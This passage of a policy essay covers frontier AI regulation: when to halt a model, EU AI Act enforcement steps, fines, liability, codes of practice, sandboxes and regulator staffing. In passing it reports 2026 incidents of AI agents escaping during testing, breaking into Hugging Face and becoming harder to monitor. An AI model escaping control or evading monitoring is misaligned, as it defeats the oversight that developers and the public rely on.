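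When the size of the harm is uncertain, officials should use the probability-weighted average, which can be far above the most likely figure. If an accident has a 90% chance of costing $5 billion and a 10% chance of costing $455 billion, the average is still $50 billion and the threshold is still 2%. An official who considered only the $5 billion figure would not act until the risk reached 20%.

Regulators can also use the calculation to help set the length of a review. Suppose the $500 million is spread evenly over 30 days, and testers have a 30% chance of preventing the harm after five days and a 50% chance after 30. The first five days cost about $83 million and are worth it if the risk is above 0.6%. The other 25 days cost $417 million and raise the chance of prevention by 20 percentage points, so they are worth it only if the risk is above 4.2%. At a risk of 3%, a full review is better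 than none, but a five-day review is better still.

### Objections to gatekeeping

A government could use the power to stop a model to punish a company it dislikes. The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic in January 2026 after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. There is no public proof that this dispute influenced the June order, but officials gave no criteria for the order, so outsiders can't rule it out. Written findings, expiry dates and quick access to a judge would make abuse harder to hide, and the FRONTIER Act includes all three. The lack of a statute gave Anthropic no protection from political misuse of this power, and arguably made such misuse easier.

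Officials will also make mistakes. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because nobody can yet build perfect safeguards. That argument is persuasive against the standard officials used in June, but less so against gatekeeping in general. Anthropic, Amazon and others are drafting a scale that rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, so a regulator using the scale could have asked for a repair while the model stayed online. Officials can also err by approving a dangerous model, which customers may then trust more because of the approval.

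The most practical objection is that delay hurts defenders. The June order took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The first to regain access had waited two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer. Attackers with other tools could continue. If defenders suffer $200 million in extra damage from losing access, the cost of delay in the example rises to $700 million and the threshold from 2% to 2.8%. Officials can reduce this cost by letting vetted defenders keep a model while suspending it for the public. That exception makes sense when the danger is misuse by customers, but not when the model may escape control, because a hospital's security team could lose control of it as easily as anyone else.

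## Enforcing the rules

Emergency powers to stop a model are for rare cases. Regulators will more often face a late report or a developer that didn't follow its published safety framework. They usually start by asking questions, and move towards a penalty if the answers are poor. The European Union has the most complete procedure of this kind for frontier AI, although it had not used the later steps as of early December 2026.

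### From a question to a fine in the EU

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes the Commission's approach during that year as "very cooperative". Officials had little choice, because they could not yet compel providers to cooperate. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, IAPP reported. Anthropic, under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, reportedly turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said that from August the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

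The table lists the steps the Commission can now take and how far it had gone with OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' break-ins in summer 2026.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | Ask for briefings and documents | Both companies had supplied them |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Sent, and replies under assessment |
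| Evaluation (Article 92) | Examine the model itself | None announced |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Tell the provider to comply or reduce a serious risk | None announced |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| Restriction or removal (Article 93) | Limit sales of the model in the EU, or have the provider withdraw it | None |

The Commission can evaluate a model when a provider's answers are insufficient, or when its Scientific Panel of independent experts issues an alert about systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can demand access to the source code and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission formally "requests" corrective measures, but it can fine a provider that ignores a request, gives misleading answers, or refuses access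 to a model.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, it must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with turnover of €100 million could lose 15% of it.

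Mätzler dates the first binding requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which looks too late because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on them on the 26th. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), some developers received no request because officials had already been in close dialogue with them. Companies therefore had a reason to talk to officials early, as the theory of responsive regulation recommends.

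OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's break-ins, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

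Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and lawyers have argued that the Commission therefore has no authority over the escapes. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's case is probably stronger for models that were already on sale when they escaped, because their providers had a continuing duty to assess the risks. If the exemption does cover escapes during testing, the EU has no penalty for some of the worst incidents of 2026, and legislators would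 need to amend the Act.

A formal case could also take years. The Commission is willing to fine large companies under its other digital laws. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) notes that it fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million under the Digital Services Act in July 2026. That was 28 months after the Commission opened the case in March 2024. A case of the same length against OpenAI or Anthropic that began in December 2026 would end in April 2029, when the models involved would be long out of date.

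The Commission seems to expect long investigations. In October it published draft procedures for some AI systems it supervises directly, including those that developers build on their own models. It would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A late fine can still deter a company that expects to be around to pay it, but it does not fix the model in the meantime. Corrective measures therefore matter more than fines while a danger continues.

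### State penalties and an early complaint

The maximum penalties under American state laws are much smaller. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI broke its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex shows how hard even a simple rule can be to enforce. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model could work independently for long periods, and its tests had not found that this model could. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project replied that an earlier,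 weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for working alone.

The attorney general or a court would have to decide whether OpenAI violated SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Confidentiality protects an innocent company, but it leaves other developers unsure how literally the state will read their frameworks. If the office looks into a complaint and decides not to act, it could publish a short letter explaining why.

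### When a broken promise is deception

Laws against deceptive business practices apply to AI developers even where no AI statute does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal version, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, whether or not the company intended to mislead them. A developer that advertises outside testing of every model and then releases one without it could therefore break the law, even though the testing was voluntary.

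The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek large penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the order.

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned safety and had been under way for weeks. An inquiry is an early step and doesn't mean the agency has found a violation.

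In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for deceptive practices. The suit alleges that they marketed ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The complaint contrasts OpenAI's public statements about safety with the harm that the state says followed, PPC Land reported. The state still has to prove these allegations. Florida law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the maximum for 100,000 customers would be $1 billion.

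Deception law is a poor fit for some safety promises. Few customers read a developer's policy on biological weapons before they subscribe, so officials may struggle to show that a false statement in it affected anyone's decision. Deception law also punishes dishonesty rather than weak standards. A company that openly drops a promise, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, faces much less legal risk than one that keeps the promise on its website and ignores it. That is fair, but it gives cautious lawyers another reason to weaken commitments, for example by replacing "will" with "may consider".

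### Whether breaking the rules pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a rational offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Regulators can use the same comparison to test whether a fine is large enough to deter a frontier developer.

A developer with annual turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to 3% of that, or $1.2 billion, in the EU, but at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. If it has a 10% chance of being caught and fined the maximum, its expected penalty is $120 million in the EU and $100,000 under SB 53. If skipping a required test lets it release a model early, and the model adds $2 billion a year to its profits, each day gained is worth about $5.5 million.

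| | EU fine | California fine |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $1.2 billion | $1 million |
| Expected penalty at 10% | $120 million | $100,000 |
| Head start that earns the same amount | 22 days | 26 minutes |
| Chance of a fine that would cancel the gain from a 30-day head start | 14% | None is high enough |

Even if California were certain to catch the developer, the fine would offset less than five hours of extra profit. The state could count several violations in one release, but it would need more than 160, each certain to result in a fine, to offset the extra profit from a 30-day head start.

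The EU figure overstates the likely penalty because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. A fine of 0.5% of turnover would reduce the expected penalty to $20 million, less than four days' profit. The Commission could raise the expected penalty by detecting more violations, which is one reason to spend money on inspectors. Removal from the market may deter a developer more than a fine. If a fifth of this company's sales were in the EU, losing them for three months would cost it $2 billion in revenue.

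The calculation leaves out some reasons to comply. Customers may leave a company that breaks safety law, and staff may resign. Many managers also want to obey the law. California's fines are small, so they probably deter companies more through bad publicity than through the money, but only if the public learns about the violation.

### Liability and safe harbours

People harmed by a model can sue its developer without waiting for a regulator. In November 2025 two advocacy groups filed seven lawsuits in California claiming that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative (MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025)). Unlike a fixed fine, damages can grow with the harm, and courts can make a company hand over internal documents that disclosure laws don't cover. Europe's revised product liability directive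 explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Lawsuits work less well for the most serious risks. If a criminal uses a model in an attack, the victims have to show that the developer's carelessness contributed to it, and the criminal might have succeeded with another model. A catastrophe could also cost more than the developer is worth. A company with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, whether the damage is $200 billion or $2 trillion, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate losses, but there are also limits to what insurers can pay.

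A safe harbour protects a company from some penalties or lawsuits if it follows a named standard or procedure. For example, since 2018 Ohio has let companies that keep a written cybersecurity programme based on a recognised framework use that programme as a defence in certain lawsuits over data breaches. Safe harbours give companies a clearer idea of what the law requires, and a small developer can follow the standard instead of paying lawyers to work out what a court might consider reasonable.

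A safe harbour from liability may lead a company to buy a certificate instead of installing a safeguard. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages, and a safeguard costing $20 million would halve the harm. The safeguard saves $25 million in damages, so the developer installs it. Then the state offers a safe harbour to any company with a certificate, which costs $2 million and defeats four-fifths of the claims. With the certificate, the developer's expected damages fall to $10 million even without the safeguard. The safeguard would now save only $5 million, so the developer buys the certificate and leaves the safeguard out. Its costs fall, but the public suffers twice as much harm as before and receives less compensation.

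Legislators can reduce this problem by making the protection depend on how well the safeguards perform in tests, and by removing it from any company that knew about a danger and did nothing. They could also limit the protection to government fines, so that injured people can still sue. The EU's code of practice is closer to a safe approach, because signing it helps a company show compliance without making it immune.

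### Too many penalties or too few

The EU's first year without penalties gives some evidence that friendly supervision doesn't persuade every company to comply. Companies had to publish summaries of their training data from August 2025, but in January 2026 leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. More than 30 companies still hadn't published detailed summaries when the Commission wrote to them in August. Some may have had an excuse, since models already on the market before August 2025 have longer to comply.

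South Korea is trying a similar delay. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A grace period is useful when companies don't know what a new law requires. It should have a fixed end, and officials should use it to find out who is not complying.

Frequent penalties also make developers slower and more guarded when they talk to regulators. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents in July 2026, before the public knew. The Commission could not yet fine them. Mondaq now advises providers to put replies through "thorough internal review", which is sensible when a wrong answer can itself lead to a fine. The replies will probably be more accurate,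 but they will also be slower, and engineers will be less likely to share a suspicion that they can't yet prove.

Regulators can encourage developers to report their own mistakes by punishing concealment much more heavily than the mistake itself. If a developer faces a $200 million fine for a hidden breach and has a 10% chance of being caught, hiding it costs $20 million on average. With a 50% discount for reporting the breach, the developer would still face a certain fine of $100 million, so it would keep quiet. The discount would have to exceed 90% to make reporting cheaper. If better monitoring raised the chance of discovery to 60%, a discount of just over 40% would be enough.

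Companies that have become too guarded stop reporting incidents voluntarily, even as journalists and victims keep finding them. They reply on the last permitted day and answer only the literal question. If the rules have become optional, the regulator repeatedly asks the same companies for the same documents and makes no decision on known violations. Uuk reported that in November a group of campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's information requests with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Using every step against a company that fixes the problem would be wrong. But if the Commission is still sending questions about the summer of 2026 a year later, with no evaluation and no published reason for stopping, developers will reasonably conclude that they can ignore the later steps.

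## Keeping the rules up to date

Even a promptly enforced rule can achieve little if it fits only models that nobody builds any more. Legislators can make a law last longer by writing broad principles, but then companies and officials have to judge what the principles require. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the choice between principles and specific rules to setting rules for driving. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is easy to understand and to check with a camera. A duty to "drive at a reasonable speed" would still make sense in fog, but a driver and a police officer might disagree about what it meant.

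Most legal duties fall between a pure principle and a pure rule. The table shows three ways to write a duty to test models.

| Version | Possible wording | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Use adequate methods to test each model | The company and the regulator disagree about "adequate" |
| In between | Test each model for skill in hacking and biology | A danger appears that nobody listed |
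| Rule | Run a named set of hacking tasks before release | New models solve every task |

A specific rule can also lock in a method. Developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. In this method, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. By 2024, research suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour might work better. A law requiring the older method would have given developers little reason to look for a replacement. Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards instead set a goal, such as how well a model must resist attempts to bypass its safeguards.

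They recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, supervise closely how developers apply them, and quickly build the expertise to do so. The duties should become more specific as good practice emerges, though some, such as what kinds of information a developer must report, can be specific from the start. American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with detailed requirements, which were burdensome and still failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and became more principle-based from the 1990s. But nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry did, which is not true of AI regulators.

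The recommendation depends on regulators being able to judge a company's methods more easily than they could prescribe them. This is plausible, since a reviewer can find a flaw in a safety case without being able to write a better one, but reviewing still takes skilled people. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong. A government that adopts the principles without the supervision has more or less chosen self-regulation. California is at some risk of this, because developers there already design their own safety frameworks, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate what those developers do.

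### The EU's code of practice

The EU has put broad duties in the AI Act and much of the detail in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code (World Internet Conference, 2025) in a process with nearly 1,000 participants (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its safety chapter. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had also co-written *From Principles to Rules*.

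The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter covers how a company respects copyright when it collects training data. Both are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, and contains ten commitments. Its main duties are:

- **Framework:** The company writes a safety framework and reassesses it at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.
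- **Risk assessment:** It must always consider four dangers, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, tests the model and normally brings in independent evaluators.
- **Protection:** It installs safeguards against misuse and secures the model's weights against theft.
- **Reporting:** It sends the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release, generally updates the report on its most capable models every six months, and reports serious incidents.
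- **Responsibility:** It decides who in the company oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who independently checks it.

Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which brings less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must prove compliance in some other way. Even for signatories, following the code alone does not guarantee compliance, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*.

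The Commission lists 21 full signatories to the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. The list includes no Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba.

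The AI Act tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code, particularly as technical standards emerge, but sets no date for one. Officials instead clarified the existing text on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of the signatory taskforce that the AI Office chairs. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the office said companies can use evidence of how customers use a model when they assess its risks after release. It also limited "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company accept a danger because competitors' models already pose it, to exceptional circumstances and required strict evidence. This limit is a useful check on the comparisons that Stelling and colleagues had warned about.

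Clarification can be slow too. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret the code's commitment on responsibilities and includes a detailed checklist. It came out on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the code. Until then, companies had to interpret the commitment themselves, though a delay matters less for a duty about job descriptions than for one about testing.

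The EU has been sensibly cautious about prescribing methods in a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. According to The National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union*, the final version made forensic detection optional because the technology for finding signs of AI in unlabelled material isn't mature enough.

### Standards, reviews and expiry dates

Technical standards are usually more detailed than a code. In the EU, officials presume that a company complies with the law if it follows an officially recognised standard, which is called a "presumption of conformity". But standards bodies often need agreement among many participants, so they can be slow to write and update standards.

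The EU found this out with its rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring or critical infrastructure. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards companies needed weren't ready. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days before the deadline. It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027, and those on AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The delay spared companies from having to guess what the standards would require, but it also penalised those that had prepared on time. The AI Act handled general-purpose models better, because the Commission could have issued common rules itself if the experts had failed to finish their code by August 2025.

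Letting an agency change a threshold, as the AI Act does with its compute threshold, is quicker than waiting for a legislature, but it only helps if the threshold still measures the right thing. A compulsory review can cover the whole rule. Suppose an agency reviews its testing rules every January and needs six months to change them. If developers adopt a new training method in February, the rules won't reflect it until July of the following year, 17 months later. The agency could respond sooner if certain events also triggered a review, such as most new models solving a required test.

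An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law, but they may let it lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives legal protections, including against antitrust claims, to companies that share technical details of attacks. It expired on 30 September 2025, as the federal government headed into a shutdown. Congress revived it in November, but only for a few months. For frontier AI, letting only the technical details of a law expire would be safer. A statute could make the duty to test models for hacking skill permanent, but have the list of approved tests expire after 18 months unless the agency renewed it.

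### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, companies test new products under supervision, with some of the usual rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one for financial technology firms in 2015, and more than 50 countries have since copied it. The FCA selects firms whose products are genuinely new and likely to benefit British consumers. It assigns each firm a case officer, who helps design the test and explains the regulations. The firm then tries its product on a limited number of customers for six months, reports regularly, and submits a final report when it leaves.

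Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, studied whether this helped firms to raise money. The FCA had accepted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. Using funding data from 2014 to mid-2019, the researchers compared firms that had entered with firms that would enter later. In the two years after entry, firms raised about 15% more (roughly $700,000), and their probability of raising any money rose by 50%. A second comparison, with similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same increase. The published version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out more patents.

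Smaller and younger firms gained most, and firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. This suggests that investors trusted the FCA's selection and that inexperienced managers benefited from its advice. Most of the extra money came in the first two quarters, so investors may have been responding to a firm's acceptance rather than to its test results.

The evidence is fairly good but not conclusive, because the FCA did not choose firms at random. The 2020 paper also measured benefits to firms, but it was too early to measure the effects on consumers or financial stability, so a regulator can't conclude from it that relaxing rules was safe.

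A sandbox could help a start-up that wants to test a medical assistant built on somebody else's model. It suits frontier developers much less. They raise billions of dollars, so an extra $700,000 would make no difference, and they already employ many lawyers. More importantly, the FCA limits harm by capping the number of customers, which would not have contained the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, since they needed no customers to cause harm. The United States also has few federal rules on frontier models to relax. The most useful parts for a frontier regulator to copy are the case officer, who learns about a product while the company is still testing it, and the final report.

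### Who knows enough to write the rules

Regulators need developers' expertise to write good rules, but developers benefit from weak ones. IAPP reported that when the Commission received the EU's code, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". She meant this as a reason for companies to sign, but a sceptic could read it as a criticism of the code.

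Giving independent experts control of the draft was a reasonable compromise, because companies could comment without having the last word. The taskforce that now discusses the code's meaning has a narrower membership of signatories, with the AI Office as chair. A company that failed to get a concession during drafting could get it there by persuading officials to interpret a commitment leniently. The AI Office published a report on the July meeting, so outsiders can see some of what it decided. It could also invite independent experts to comment on important interpretations before adopting them.

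### When competitors agree on safety

Developers could also write common safety rules, as the White House Accord encourages, but competition law limits what rivals may agree on. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the combination would protect established companies from competition. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver.

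Others thought the companies could already collaborate on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and didn't need an antitrust waiver. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department can also review a proposed collaboration in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it.

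Sharing technical warnings is the safest kind of cooperation under antitrust law. A 2014 statement by the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. An agreement to slow development is much riskier because, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains, a court could see it as competitors restricting output. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees, arguing that preventing a catastrophe increases output and promotes competition. No court seems to have decided the question for frontier AI.

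Even an agreement on safeguards can hold back improvements. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they cooperated on technology to clean exhaust fumes and agreed not to do better than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. AI companies could likewise agree to treat a minimum standard as a maximum. Any legal protection for such agreements should therefore exclude promises not to exceed the standard.

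Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A person familiar with the bill told Bloomberg that it had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The exemption seems reasonable, because a company that hides a new danger from its competitors leaves the public less safe. The case for letting companies set a common pace in private is weaker, because if developers need to slow down, a government can impose the same waiting period on all of them, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a rule.

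### Signs that rules are out of date

A test stops being useful when every model gets the same result. If every model solves a hacking test, the regulator can no longer tell which is most dangerous and needs a harder test. UK AISI needed one after GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy. If every model passes a test of its safeguards, the safeguards may be good or the test may be too easy. The regulator can find out by checking whether a model with deliberately weakened safeguards also passes, which would show that the test is too easy.

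Rules that require abandoned methods are harder for outsiders to spot, because a company may keep running an old procedure just to satisfy inspectors. Regulators could ask developers each year which required tests had changed a decision about a model. If no developer can name a decision that a test affected, the regulator should replace or drop the test.

Principles become outdated less visibly, because a requirement for "adequate" testing still sounds right after the methods have changed. The warning sign is a regulator that accepts every company's interpretation of the principles. Uuk reported that in November 2026 campaigners and researchers told EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, officials would struggle to tell whether a company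 had updated its methods or only its framework.

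## Keeping the regulator competent and independent

A regulator can check a company's claims only if it employs people who understand them and can challenge the company without hurting their own careers. Both conditions are hard to meet in frontier AI because the few experts could earn far more by joining a developer.

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator's decisions are bent towards the interests of the companies it regulates. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) uses a stricter definition, which counts a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence is the cause. Under this definition, lobbying for a good law isn't capture, and neither is an agency's honest mistake that benefits a company.

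### How companies influence officials

In early 2024 Kevin Wei, then a fellow at the research institute RAND, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer. In 13 of the interviews, experts named lobbying as an important route of influence. Industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023 and accounted for 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year.

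Even more experts (in 15 interviews) pointed to agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others. A developer that publishes its own safety policy before any regulator has written one gives legislators a ready-made starting point. Companies can also withhold information or make an argument too technical for officials to follow. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that good intentions don't help much here because policymakers who recognise their own ignorance ask the experts, who work for the dominant companies.

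Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook. Experts in seven interviews worried about the industry's status, because politicians like to be seen with famous executives and tend to trust people who build models over people who study them. An official who hopes for a job at a developer also has a reason not to offend it, though the experts disagreed about how much this had mattered so far.

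Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They feared weak rules, or none, much more than strict rules designed to keep out competitors, which only three discussed. One interviewee said developers did not yet have a business worth protecting. That is no longer true, so the worry about large companies using regulation against small ones deserves more weight than it got in 2024.

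Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three AI summits, and found 249 cases. The most common were the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and companies' breaches or contentious interpretations of existing law. The count is good evidence that these tactics are widespread, but weaker evidence of capture in Wei's sense, because a company can complain about excessive regulation without changing any policy, and such complaints are sometimes justified.

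Groups outside the AI industry also have an interest in swaying a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies could all try to use a central AI regulator to protect their own work from automation.

### What each regulator has to work with

| | CAISI | UK AISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
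| Staff | Fewer than a third of UK AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | About 145, of whom roughly 40 work on the safety of advanced models |
| Yearly budget | $10 million to $15 million | £66 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Pay | Ordinary federal scales stop a little below $200,000 | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | Recently advertised at $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed |
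| What it can test with | Models without safeguards, by agreement; classified settings | Early access to models, by agreement; priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion | A legal right to demand access; outside evaluators |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the lower figure for CAISI's budget, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's estimate was higher, but both are tiny compared with what the industry spends. A developer that barely met the $1 billion research threshold in Anthropic's proposed framework would spend 100 times CAISI's $10 million on research.

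CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

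Britain has done better. Its science department, DSIT, says in its annual report that UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute supplements civil service pay with a special allowance, which makes up almost half of its top salary of £145,000, according to its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. That is still modest for the field. Sam Altman claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, each enough to fund CAISI for ten years, though Meta disputed how common such offers were.

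The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three and perhaps the hardest time recruiting. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, reported that the office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes slow hiring largely to rigid EU pay scales. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen put the safety unit's staff at over 40, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, while The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported 36. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people in summer 2026, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027.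 That would bring the total to about 111. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

A small budget also affects what testers find. In July 2026, UK AISI warned that low-budget evaluations can underestimate a model's hacking ability because results depend on how much computing power the testers use, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An underfunded regulator may therefore report in good faith that a dangerous model is safe.

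### A small field

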